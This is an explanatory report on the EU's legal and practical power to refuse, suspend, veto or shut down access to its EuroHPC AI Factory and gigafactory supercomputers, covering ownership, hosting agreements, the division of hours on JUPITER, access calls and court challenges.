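# EuroHPC AI Factories and AI Gigafactories: can the EU withhold the computing power it pays for?

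## What the EU's public AI computing network is

The European Union part-owns a network of supercomputers. Since 2024 it has been turning many of the sites into AI Factories, which offer machines equipped for artificial intelligence and support services to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or the Joint Undertaking), an EU body in Luxembourg, buys the machines and allocates time on them. The EU also plans much larger sites, called AI Gigafactories. The Commission opened a call for up to seven on 30 July 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), but none had been built by 4 December.

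To halt AI development in a private data centre, a government needs a law that lets it order the company to stop. If the government owns the computers, it could, on the face of it, stop lending them out instead. Whether the EU could halt AI development this way depends on who owns which machines, who runs them, and how much AI training happens on them.

### Why chips give a hold over training

A large AI model is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its predictions miss, and nudges the weights so that the next miss is smaller, over and over. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), thousands of them at once. The chips exchange results constantly, so they normally sit close together on a very fast internal network. For the largest models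 a run lasts weeks or months. Its size is a matter of multiplication:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time spent on useful work × duration in seconds

A smaller site can therefore train a large model by running for longer, within limits. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for three months would take about a year on 25,000 of the same chips, provided the smaller cluster can hold the model and works as efficiently. But a developer who finishes nine months after its competitors may release a model that is already out of date.

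The Council of the European Union made a similar distinction when it argued for gigafactories in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It expected the most advanced AI Factories to develop mainly middle-range models. It expected developers of the next generation of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factories have. The recitals contain no calculation for that multiple, and the Council was justifying a large investment, so the figure is safer to read as a rough scale than as a threshold.

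Code and data are hard to keep from anyone because copying them costs almost nothing. A large training run also needs thousands of chips, which can't be copied, in one place for a long time. Few buildings can offer that, and whoever runs the building can disable a login or cut the power. This is the whole argument that controlling the machines might bring control of the training.

Withholding a machine has limited effect because developers save the partly trained weights at regular intervals, so that a hardware fault does not erase months of work, and anyone who holds the latest copy can continue training on another cluster. Once training ends, the model runs on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Control of a machine therefore matters before and during training, and mostly against developers who have no other machine to use.

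### The Joint Undertaking and its legal basis

A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up with partners to carry out research programmes. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) permits such bodies. Article 188 gives the decision to the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states vote on a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament gives a non-binding opinion. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which still governs the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and its 2026 amendment both cite these articles at the start.

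On this basis, the Joint Undertaking's regulation deals with research and infrastructure, and lets a public body buy machines, fund projects and allocate computing time. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is an internal-market law that binds AI developers whoever owns the computers they use. The Joint Undertaking's mission, in Article 3(1), is to build a "world-leading" system of computers and to widen its use to many public and private users. That paragraph does not task it with restraining anyone's AI work. A decision to withhold computing time would have to rest on something else, such as ownership of a machine, the rules of access or a clause in a contract.

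The Council created the Joint Undertaking in 2018, through Regulation (EU) 2018/1488, to develop and maintain a European supercomputing infrastructure for science and industry, with applications such as weather forecasting, new materials and drug design. The 2021 regulation replaced the first one, gave the body a new mission, financed it from the EU's 2021–2027 budget and set it to end on 31 December 2033. The hosts can then take over its machines and repay it their remaining value, so any control that depends on the Joint Undertaking owning the machines is also temporary.

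In June 2024, the Council amended the regulation to add AI Factories, making AI a separate task for the Joint Undertaking. The Joint Undertaking chose the sites in three rounds: seven in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six in October 2025.

The latest change, Regulation 2026/150, took effect on 20 January 2026, as the European Commission announced in *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). It added gigafactories and a wider role in quantum technology. The Joint Undertaking's task is "to develop and operate" the AI Factories, but only "to support the establishment of, and access to" the gigafactories, which industry-led consortia will run. The public side therefore has less direct control over the machines at the gigafactories.

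The Joint Undertaking's members are the Union, represented by the Commission; the Participating States; and private associations, currently one each for supercomputing, for data and AI, and for quantum technology. Its Governing Board makes the decisions. Under the 2021 regulation, only the Union and the Participating States have representatives on the Board, although the Joint Undertaking's slides sometimes list the private associations there too.

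The EU's computing network has users and board members from outside the EU. By November 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* page listed 39 states, made up of all 27 EU members and 12 other countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Israel. Canada, the newest, joined on 30 October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, the network's fastest machine, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

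### The network at the end of 2026

In December 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page reported 19 AI Factories and 13 antennas. The factories are in 16 EU countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland.

An antenna is a national service point with no AI supercomputer of its own, so a country can join the network without buying one. The antenna's staff help local companies and researchers, who compute remotely on a partner AI Factory's machine. The British antenna, for instance, works with HammerHAI in Stuttgart, and the Belgian one with the factory in Jülich. Because the chips are at the partner factory, anyone who wanted to cut off an antenna's users would have to do it there.

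EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, gives EUR 2.6 billion as the amount "mobilised" for AI Factories and antennas, a word that does not separate money spent from money promised. The plan was for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, with around 25,000 advanced AI chips at each of the largest sites. A larger figure of about EUR 10 billion is also in circulation, but it covers investment in both supercomputing and AI Factories over 2021–2027.

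Nineteen factories does not mean nineteen finished AI machines. A slide deck of January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, shows how far along each site was:

| State of the AI Factories, January 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a supercomputer already planned or installed under the wider EuroHPC programme | 3 | Jülich (JUPITER), France (Alice Recoque), Greece (Daedalus) |
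| Offering an older machine until a new one or an upgrade arrives | 6 | Finland (LUMI), Italy (Leonardo), Barcelona (MareNostrum 5) |
| Awaiting a new system | 10 | Stuttgart, Vienna, Amsterdam, Vilnius |

At the start of 2026, the eight systems in operation held 30,324 GPUs of several generations, and the Joint Undertaking expected the next three machines to add another 27,104. The eight systems together therefore had not many more chips than one of the big AI Factories is supposed to have.

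Some of the new hardware has since arrived. JUPITER ranked fifth in the November edition of the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo, appeared on the list for the first time, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Alice Recoque is due in 2027. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a standard linear algebra problem, which is a fair guide to their performance in scientific computing but only a rough guide to how well they train AI models.

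### Who "Brussels" is

"Brussels" here covers several actors, one of them in Luxembourg, so it is imprecise to say that Brussels could switch the network off.

The people who can actually stop a training run on JUPITER work for its hosting entity, the organisation that houses and runs the machine, in this case the supercomputing centre at Jülich. The Commission proposes legislation and votes for the Union on the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, but it does not run the computer. The Council of the European Union could change the regulation, but that requires a Commission proposal, an opinion from Parliament and probably many months. The Joint Undertaking owns the largest machines and part-owns others, and its Executive Director represents it in law. However, it allocates only the Union's share of the computing time, which the Council capped at half of each machine's total. The states that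 helped to pay for a machine divide the rest.

These actors may want different things. A state that has spent heavily on a national AI project may be reluctant to interrupt it just because the Commission is worried, and the Commission may be equally reluctant to interrupt a project it has funded.

### Four kinds of withholding, five tests

Withholding, in this setting, is any act by which a public body denies computing time. It comes in four kinds.

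To refuse is to turn down an application before any computing starts. It disturbs no running work, and it touches only people who apply.

Suspension means freezing or ending a user's existing access. It can interrupt a training run, so it requires grounds in the terms the user accepted and someone at the host to disable the account.

A veto is the power to block a customer or a decision that another party wants to accept. It matters most where the public side does not run the machine itself, as at a gigafactory. The 2021 regulation provides a narrower veto that lets a Participating State block the use of its own national money for applicants established on its territory, but not their access to a computer.

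To shut down is to turn the machine off or close it to everyone. This is what people usually picture when they speak of a switch. It is the bluntest of the four, because shutting down a site to stop one AI developer also cuts off the climate modellers and chemists who use it.

Each of these acts would have to pass five tests to work as a real switch over AI development.

A body has the legal power to act if it can cite an article, an access rule or a contract clause that permits the act, and if that ground would survive a challenge from the user. An official does not have this power merely by sitting on the right board.

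Under the 2021 regulation, the Joint Undertaking's supercomputers are physically located in EU member states, within reach of EU and national courts. The host's staff would still have to carry out any order from Luxembourg to idle the chips.

Whether a procedure is fast enough depends on how long the training run lasts. A four-month procedure can't stop a run that finishes in three months, though it would work well for refusing the next application.

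The effect of a successful order to withhold computing power depends on how much of Europe's AI computing it covers. If most of Europe's AI training takes place on commercial clusters, even perfect control over the public ones would not affect most of that training.

Whether a user can go elsewhere depends partly on money. A well-funded laboratory that loses its account can copy its saved weights to a commercial cloud and lose perhaps a few weeks. A start-up or university group that depends on free public computing time may have no other way to pay for chips, so even a plain refusal, the mildest of the four acts, could end its project.

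## Who owns and runs the AI Factory supercomputers

The Joint Undertaking owns the largest machines in the AI Factories outright, although the Union pays no more than half of their cost. Article 9 of the 2021 regulation requires the Joint Undertaking to entrust each supercomputer to a hosting entity, typically a national or university computing centre, so it could not run the machines with its own staff unless the law changed.

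### Who pays and who holds title

The rules differ by class of machine. In 2021 the Council of the European Union distinguished high-end supercomputers, which reach at least exascale speed (a billion billion operations per second), from mid-range ones, which are up to ten times slower, and industrial-grade ones, which meet companies' stricter demands on security and confidentiality. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added AI-optimised supercomputers, which are designed mainly to train large general-purpose AI models and run new AI applications.

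| Class of machine | Most the Union pays | Who holds title | When title can pass | Most hours the Union gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (JUPITER, Alice Recoque) | 50% of purchase and running costs | Joint Undertaking | From five years after the acceptance test | 50% |
| AI-optimised (the new Stuttgart machine) | 50% of purchase and running costs | Joint Undertaking | From five years after the acceptance test | 50% |
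| Mid-range (Daedalus) | 35% of purchase and running costs | Joint Undertaking and the funding states together | After full depreciation | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | 35% of purchase costs | Joint Undertaking, alone or with private partners | From four years after the acceptance test | 35% |

The acceptance test checks that a newly installed machine meets its specification. The country or group of countries behind the host pays whatever the Union does not. For industrial-grade machines, a consortium of private partners pays the remainder.

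The Union's stake in a mid-range supercomputer matches its share of the price, so if it pays 35%, it owns 35%. The Joint Undertaking pays half the price of a high-end or AI-optimised supercomputer but owns all of it. If ownership let the Joint Undertaking withhold computing power, that would be clearest with these machines, which are the best suited to training large AI models.

An upgrade belongs to whoever owns the original machine, so LISA, the upgrade to Leonardo in Italy, has the same owner as Leonardo. The Union pays the same percentage of LISA as it paid of Leonardo. The 2024 amendment removed the EUR 150 million ceiling on Union spending on upgrades and the limit of one upgrade per machine, which makes it easier to add AI chips to older systems. LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 began under the 2018 regulation, before the 2021 one, and the 2018 regulation still governs actions begun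 under it, so a site that adds a new machine next to an old one may have to follow two sets of rules.

For high-end and AI-optimised machines, the Governing Board can decide after five years to transfer the machine to its host, sell it to someone else or decommission it. For mid-range machines, the regulation requires the Joint Undertaking's part to pass to the host once the machine has fully depreciated. The residual value that the host repays is likely to be small. A clause in *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples*, from the contract-clause website Law Insider, applies linear depreciation over five years, so a machine bought for EUR 100 million loses EUR 20 million of book value a year. If the count starts at the acceptance test, the book value reaches zero on the first day that a transfer is possible, and the host gets the machine for almost nothing.

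The Joint Undertaking ends at the end of 2033, so a machine that passes its acceptance test after 2028 will not reach five years under its ownership. Title to the machine will pass in the winding-up instead. The Joint Undertaking's ownership can also shrink earlier if an AI Factory grows into a gigafactory, because it will then own only the part of the enlarged computing infrastructure that matches the Union's contribution.

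### The Hosting Agreement, step by step

The Governing Board selects the host through a public call, after independent experts evaluate the applications. It considers the total cost of the proposed machine, the applicant's experience with similar systems, the quality and security of the building, and written proof that the host's country will cover the costs that the Union does not. In 2024 the Council added criteria for AI-optimised machines, such as a nearby or well-connected data centre and a credible plan for helping AI start-ups. An existing host can apply to become an AI Factory with its current machine if it can show that the machine is big enough to train large general-purpose models.

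The Joint Undertaking must sign a Hosting Agreement with the chosen host before it starts buying the machine. The *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) approved two model agreements for the AI Factories, one for new AI-optimised supercomputers and one for AI upgrades. Any deviation from the models for a new host needs the Board's prior approval. A clause letting the Joint Undertaking halt a training run on safety grounds would therefore need the Board's approval, whether in the models or in a single contract. HLRS, the supercomputing centre of the University of Stuttgart, has signed a Hosting Agreement and will operate its new machine for the Joint Undertaking.

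EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range machines, gives the clearest account of the host's duties. It names GRNET, the Greek research network operator, as host, so it is relevant to Daedalus, the machine on which the Greek AI Factory relies. The draft is unfinished, with a circular definition of a mid-range machine, and the duties may be worded differently in the model agreements approved for AI Factories two years later.

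Under the draft, the host runs the machine "in the name and on behalf of" the Joint Undertaking. It must keep the machine working and secure so that users have access for the whole life of the contract, apply the Joint Undertaking's access rules to the Union's hours, and report incidents without delay. The host alone is responsible for the staff who do this work. It must also keep the EuroHPC machine functionally separate from its national systems, and physically separate as far as possible. The Council wanted the separation so that a host could verify the running costs of the European machine. As a side effect, a host could idle that machine and leave the national ones running.

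The host must set up a certified audit procedure covering running costs and the hours users consume, and must send the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board a report by 31 January each year on the year before. The regulation also requires contracts to let the Commission, the Joint Undertaking, the EU's Court of Auditors, its anti-fraud office and its public prosecutor carry out on-the-spot checks. The Executive Director monitors the machines between reports and checks whether users keep to their access rights. The audits mainly serve to catch misspent money and miscounted hours. A training run that lasted from February to May might stand out in the figures, but the report containing them would not be due until the following January.

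If the host breaks the agreement, the draft provides for liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for particular failures, and for termination by the Joint Undertaking for specific reasons. Termination would be difficult because the Joint Undertaking would still own a supercomputer that relies on someone else's building, power and cooling, and it would have to find another host to run it. Damages would compensate the Joint Undertaking only afterwards, so they would be of little use for stopping a run in progress.

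Union law governs the agreement, and the law of the host's country (German law for JUPITER) fills the gaps. Each agreement must contain an arbitration clause under Article 272 TFEU, which sends disputes to the Court of Justice of the European Union rather than to private arbitrators. A host that refused an instruction would have to defend itself before that court, though probably long after the training run had ended.

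### How money turns into hours

The Union's return on its investment is a share of the machine's time. For high-end and AI-optimised supercomputers, Article 17 sets it in direct proportion to the Union's payment:

Union's share of hours = Union's contribution ÷ total cost of ownership

The total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus the running costs until the machine is transferred to a new owner or shut down. For an AI-optimised machine, the running costs include AI support services. The Governing Board's access rules do not cover the computing hours left to the states.

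The formula is slightly different for industrial-grade machines, where the Union's share of computing time depends only on how much of the purchase price it pays. Suppose such a machine costs EUR 60 million to buy and EUR 40 million to run. The Union could pay 35% of the purchase price, or EUR 21 million, and get 35% of the hours for 21% of the total cost. Private partners would pay the other EUR 79 million and get most of the hours.

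The percentages limit what the Union can buy with its own money, but a state can give it more. Since January 2026, a regulation of the Council of the European Union has let member states give the Joint Undertaking hours on their supercomputers, AI Factories or gigafactories. Those hours become Union access time, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies. A state could use this route to give the Joint Undertaking control of a larger part of its machine, but the regulation does not oblige any state to do so.

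Union hours and national hours are not always allocated separately. When the Joint Undertaking signed the contract for the Stuttgart machine, it announced that it would allocate access jointly with HammerHAI, the AI Factory there (EuroHPC JU, 2026). This may give the Joint Undertaking some influence over projects that use German hours, but it also gives the German side a say over all the hours, so neither clearly gains control.

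### JUPITER in numbers

JUPITER is the best test case because the Joint Undertaking owns all of it. The call that led to its selection, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of a Hosting Entity* (2021), capped the Joint Undertaking's contribution at 50% of the total cost and at EUR 250 million.

The budget for buying and running JUPITER is EUR 500 million. The Joint Undertaking pays EUR 250 million, the most the call allowed, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay EUR 125 million each. The Union's share of the hours is therefore 250 ÷ 500, or 50%. If the total had been EUR 600 million, the same contribution would have given the Union only about 42%, so a cap in euros can push its share below the legal maximum when a machine gets more expensive. A year later, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Expression of Interest for the selection of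 a Hosting Entity* (2022) raised the cap for the next high-end machine to EUR 300 million.

The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU with a conventional processor. If every chip worked all year, that would make:

24,000 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 210 million chip-hours a year

The Union and Germany would each get about 105 million of them. Maintenance and faults lower the actual totals but don't change the split.

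Suppose an AI developer wants the whole machine for 30 days. The run would use 24,000 × 720, or about 17 million chip-hours, and Germany's half of the year would cover six such runs. The division of hours would allow Germany to grant the request, because the Union's 50% is a share of the machine's time and doesn't reserve 12,000 chips. Even if the Joint Undertaking, which owns the chips, refused this developer every hour it controls, the developer could still train on all 24,000 during German time. In practice Germany would be unlikely to give one developer the entire machine for a month, because it has many researchers to serve.

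The operators, who can cut off a user's access to JUPITER, work for Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre to which the supercomputing centre belongs. The German federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia own the research centre, and they paid the German half of JUPITER's cost alongside the Joint Undertaking. Ownership of JUPITER could also pass to Jülich, but not before 2030, because the machine only opened in 2025.

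### What the owner can order by itself

The Joint Undertaking can set the conditions for the Union's computing hours, and decline to grant them, without asking the host. It signs the purchase contract for a high-end or AI-optimised machine, and its Governing Board can exclude suppliers for security reasons. The Joint Undertaking can also decline to launch or fund an upgrade. It has some financial leverage over an existing machine because it reimburses the Union's part of the running costs through a grant agreement, and could presumably stop paying a host that broke the terms. That would strain the host's budget, but the machine would keep running as long as the host or its government covered the costs.

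The regulation allows the Governing Board to decommission a high-end or AI-optimised machine only after five years and in accordance with the Hosting Agreement. A clause reproduced by Law Insider goes further and makes any transfer, sale or decommissioning subject to the "mutual agreement of the parties". Where a contract includes that wording, the host can veto the owner's decision to decommission the machine.

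The Joint Undertaking's powers can be read more broadly, and this reading is fairly convincing for the Union's hours. A host that acts on someone's behalf would ordinarily expect to take their instructions, and the draft agreement for mid-range machines provides for this. It frees the host from liability for incidents caused by "instructions or specifications" from the Joint Undertaking. If the Joint Undertaking told Jülich to stop a job that was using Union hours in breach of the access rules, Jülich would have a duty to apply those rules and would run little risk in obeying.

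The EU's legal case for withholding access to the whole machine is much weaker. Article 17 allocates the remaining hours to the states that paid for them, so an order to shut everyone out would take away time that belongs to Germany. The host also has a duty to provide access. The Joint Undertaking's Statutes, the internal rules annexed to the regulation, limit its bodies to the regulation's objectives, which concern building computing capacity and widening its use. The regulation lets the Union demand direct access to the machines for emergencies, security and defence, but it is hard to interpret this power to grant access as a power to deny it to everyone.

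The Joint Undertaking can expect the host's staff to carry out an order affecting the Union's share of computing time, because the contract requires it. To stop a project that uses Germany's share, the Joint Undertaking would have to persuade the German federal government and the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia.

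## How access to an AI Factory is granted, refused and ended

The Joint Undertaking allocates the Union's computing hours through calls for applications, each with its own rules on who may apply, how many hours they can have and for how long. It can refuse an AI developer, or end its access, only on grounds that these rules or the wider law provide. For example, a start-up in Lisbon might need 400,000 GPU hours to train a language model. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so a thousand processors would take about 17 days.

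### Choosing a way in

Companies choose between three modes of access. Playground is for beginners, Fast Lane is for small companies that already know how to use a supercomputer, and Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU hours. Researchers have a separate AI mode, and anyone with a very large scientific project can apply for Extreme Scale Access, which is not specific to AI.

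EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls* set out the terms of the industrial modes. Its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) and user-day presentation (2025), both sets of slides, cover most of the rest.

| Mode | Size of award | Length | Time to a decision | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, on one machine | 1 to 3 months | Up to 2 working days | Eligibility and a technical check, in order of arrival |
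| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU hours, on one machine | 1 to 3 months | Up to 4 working days | Approval in order of arrival |
| Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU hours | Up to 12 months | Evaluation after each of two cut-off dates a month | A panel of experts |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Fixed amount | 6 months | 1 month | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node hours | 12 months | 6 months | Peer review, then the Governing Board |

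A node is one server, typically with four GPUs on the large EuroHPC systems. The length of the science awards is uncertain, because preliminary slides that EuroHPC JU (2026) presented in June give 12 months.

The quick access modes provide little computing time. The largest Fast Lane award equals 23 GPUs running continuously for three months, or all of JUPITER running for about two hours. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it may be enough to adapt an existing one. The Lisbon start-up needs eight times the Fast Lane limit, so it has to apply for Large Scale.

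The industrial modes are free for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, while larger companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. When the Joint Undertaking first set up paid access, it planned to base prices on each machine's total cost of ownership and to spend the fees on running the machines (EuroHPC JU, 2021). The Joint Undertaking therefore loses fees if it refuses a large AI company.

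The Joint Undertaking also limits each group's share of its overall access time. The June 2025 slides allow up to 30% for the industrial modes and up to 25% for AI for Science. If those ceilings applied to JUPITER alone, industry could have at most 30% of the Union's half, or 15% of the machine. That is about 31 million chip-hours a year, nearly twice what one developer would use with all of JUPITER for a month. One very large training run could therefore fit under the ceiling, but it would leave little for the start-ups that the programme is meant to help.

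### Who may apply

Eligibility depends mainly on the applicant's location. For machines that the Joint Undertaking acquired after 2020, the applicant must be in an EU member state or in a country associated with the EU's Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure, or Horizon Europe, which funds research, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. For older machines, association with Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, is enough. EuroHPC JU's published list of eligible countries for the older machines includes Albania, Tunisia and the United Kingdom.

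The industrial modes accept only companies. AI for Science accepts universities, research institutes, public authorities, and companies that take part in EU-funded research projects. A Lisbon company with fewer than 250 staff meets all of these conditions before anyone examines its model.

### What the reviewers look at

The Joint Undertaking has run the review of applications itself since the end of 2022, when it took over from PRACE, a European partnership of supercomputing centres. The fullest public description of the steps is in the rules it issued in 2024 for AI and data-intensive applications, an access mode that preceded the current ones. Under those rules, an office at the Joint Undertaking first checked the paperwork and could reject an applicant for using an out-of-date version of the project template. The hosting entity then judged whether the project could run on its machine,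 and the application failed if it decided the project could not.

Two independent experts scored the remaining applications from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A project needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total, so three scores of 3 were not enough. Projects that passed received computing hours in the order they had applied, until the hours ran out. On Leonardo, for instance, the Joint Undertaking offered about 546,000 node hours in fixed portions of 50,000, enough for ten projects, so a good application could get nothing if ten others that passed had arrived first.

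For today's Large Scale calls, the AI Factories Industrial Innovation Group selects applicants based on the expert panel's evaluation. Start-ups that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for new companies, skip the evaluation and have priority, as do EU-funded research projects that apply for AI for Science. To screen all applicants' models for danger, the Joint Undertaking would have to end these exemptions or do the screening when the EU awards the original grant.

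None of the published criteria for the AI access modes concern dangerous capabilities, model size or compliance with the AI Act, either in the 2024 rules or in the public descriptions of the current calls. If anything, a larger model would help an applicant, because the Joint Undertaking describes the AI Factories as a means of developing large AI models.

An expert who thought a project dangerous might still stop it with a low impact score, since a mark below 3 on that criterion was enough to reject an application in 2024. This would be an unreliable way to control access. The experts read a plan, and many of a model's capabilities show up only during or after training. They also had to judge the project's "potential impacts and contributions", which an applicant would read as a question about benefits. The Playground and Fast Lane modes don't appear to have a scored review at all.

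The word "ethical" gives the Joint Undertaking slightly stronger grounds for refusal. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Factories calls* (2024) says the 2024 access call aimed to support ethical artificial intelligence, with a particular focus on foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The 2025 slides similarly emphasise ethics in AI for Science. But the Joint Undertaking presents ethics as an aim of the call, and in 2024 the experts did not score it separately. If the Joint Undertaking refused an applicant on ethics alone, the applicant could ask what it had failed to do.

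### What the user promises

Under the 2024 procedure, a start-up whose application succeeded accepted the award on the Joint Undertaking's online platform. This sent a notice to the hosting entity, which then contacted the start-up to arrange access.

In return, AI Factory users generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the results, and submit a report when their access ends. In 2024, they also promised not to use the results for military purposes. The project leader needed an employment contract lasting at least three months beyond the end of the award. Users made no general promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft or tell the Joint Undertaking what the model could do.

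The report was due within three months of the end of the project. A team that trained a model from January to December could therefore wait until the following March to report its results. If it sent no report, the Joint Undertaking could bar every member of the research group from future calls, but by then the training run would be over. The host can see much earlier that a job is running and how many chips it uses, but it cannot tell from this what the model has learned.

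### Refusing, reducing and ending an award

The Joint Undertaking can refuse an application if the applicant is ineligible, the paperwork is wrong, the project can't run on the machine, the scores are too low or no computing hours are left. The public call pages list no grounds for suspending a running award or ending it early. Any power to do so would have to come from the Access Policy, which the Governing Board adopts for all the machines, from the Terms of Reference, which set detailed conditions for the calls, or from the computing centre's own terms of use.

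The 2024 rules said that the total amount of computing time "cannot be changed". The sentence appeared in a passage about extensions, so its main purpose was presumably to stop users from asking for more. But if the Joint Undertaking wanted to cut a user's hours, the user could still cite that sentence against the cut.

Awards also expire. A Playground or Fast Lane user has to apply again after three months at most, and a Large Scale user after a year. The Joint Undertaking could stop working with a developer by letting the award lapse and rejecting the next application. This is slower than cutting the user off, but it interferes with no existing right. The Joint Undertaking lacks only a published criterion that would justify the refusal.

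The Governing Board could add such a condition without asking the Council to change the regulation. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page, the Board adopted the first Access Policy on 5 March 2021 and made a third amendment in July 2024, and a fourth appeared in April 2025. The Joint Undertaking opened the Playground call on the day it published the fourth amendment. A new rule could, for example, require anyone applying for more than a million GPU hours to submit a plan for testing the model. The Board would have to tie the rule to the Joint Undertaking's mission, which is easier for a condition on how people use public machines than for a general policy of slowing AI down.

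### Strategic projects and emergencies

As an exception, Article 17(8) of the regulation lets the Joint Undertaking reserve computing time for projects that are strategic for the Union. The Governing Board has used it for Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather. In EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024), the Board endorsed the Executive Director's choice of the project for 2025 and 2026. It did the same for 2027 and 2028 in October 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page. The reservation leaves fewer hours for other users, but because the Board decides before each period starts, nobody has to lose an award that is already running.

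There is no time for that kind of planning in an emergency, so the Union can use its right of direct access without a call. On a busy machine, the host would have to make room by at least holding other users' jobs in the queue and perhaps interrupting some of them. Delayed users would keep their awards and could presumably carry on once the urgent work was finished.

To use the emergency rule against an AI developer, the Union would need a real emergency project big enough to fill the machine, such as a large set of flood forecasts or a search for drugs in a pandemic. The danger from the developer's own model would not qualify, because stopping a computation is not a use of computing time. Even if the Union called a dangerous model a security matter, the rule would only entitle it to run a project of its own.

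### The legal limits on saying no

Article 16 of the regulation makes open access the default. When the Council added the AI Factories in 2024, it also included a guarantee of equitable access for public and private users, as Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI* reported. The Joint Undertaking can still choose between applicants, and has to, because there are not enough computing hours for everyone. But it would need to treat similar applicants alike, so it could not refuse the Lisbon start-up over a capability that it tolerated in a university's model.

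General EU law adds further limits. Article 296 of the TFEU requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to a hearing before an EU body takes a measure against them. Proportionality requires the body to choose the mildest measure that would achieve its aim and to avoid causing harm out of proportion to the benefit.

An applicant can enforce these limits in court. Article 263 TFEU allows anyone to whom an EU body has addressed a decision to ask the EU courts to annul it, and the General Court (2026) took a broad view of who counts as an addressee in a case against the Joint Undertaking. A consortium of 11 members had applied for a research grant in computational biomedicine and scored 8 points out of 15, below the 10 it needed. Three members sued. The Joint Undertaking argued that it had addressed its rejection only to the project's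 coordinator, who had not joined the case, and that a small minority should not be able to bring such an action. The court rejected both arguments, holding that every member counted as an addressee because the consortium had no legal personality of its own, and that an annulment would benefit all 11.

The case was about a grant, but a letter refusing computing time has much the same effect on the applicant, who could probably sue in the same way. The start-up's position is simpler than the consortium's because the start-up applied alone.

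The case also shows how long a remedy takes. The Joint Undertaking rejected the proposal in August 2022. The consortium asked for a review of the evaluation in September and got a negative answer in April 2023. The judgment came in February 2026, almost three and a half years after the rejection. By then, the machines a refused applicant wanted to use in 2022 would have been several years old.

### Could the Joint Undertaking stop the Lisbon model halfway?

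Suppose the start-up is five months into a valid 12-month award. It publishes test results showing that its half-trained model is remarkably good at finding security holes in other people's software. The start-up has kept every promise it made, but the Joint Undertaking wants to end the award.

Under the published rules, it probably could not do so lawfully. No criterion in the calls mentions capability, and the Joint Undertaking's mission would not make up for that. Unless a clause in the Access Policy, the Terms of Reference or the host's terms covers the situation, the decision would have no legal basis, and a court could annul it for that reason alone.

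The Joint Undertaking's best reply might be that a model which finds security holes could serve as a weapon, and that users promise not to put their results to military use. But that promise, as worded in the 2024 rules, covers what the applicant does with the results, and the start-up has done nothing military with them. The reply would be much stronger if the application had been misleading, for example if the start-up had asked for hours to train a customer-service assistant but was building a hacking tool. The Joint Undertaking could then say that it had never approved this project, and an EU body can normally withdraw a decision obtained with false information.

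The Governing Board could also amend the Access Policy as soon as it heard about the model. It could apply a new clause to future applicants with little difficulty. But EU courts protect legitimate expectations, so the Board would need a strong public interest to apply the clause to an award that the start-up had already accepted on other terms. Averting a serious risk of cyberattacks might qualify.

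Even with a suitable clause, ending the award might be disproportionate. The Joint Undertaking could first pause the run and ask for an independent test, or let training finish on condition that the start-up keeps the weights off the internet. A court would ask why the Joint Undertaking had tried neither. If it had evidence of an imminent attack, the court would be more likely to accept immediate termination, though the police or a cybersecurity agency might then be better placed to act.

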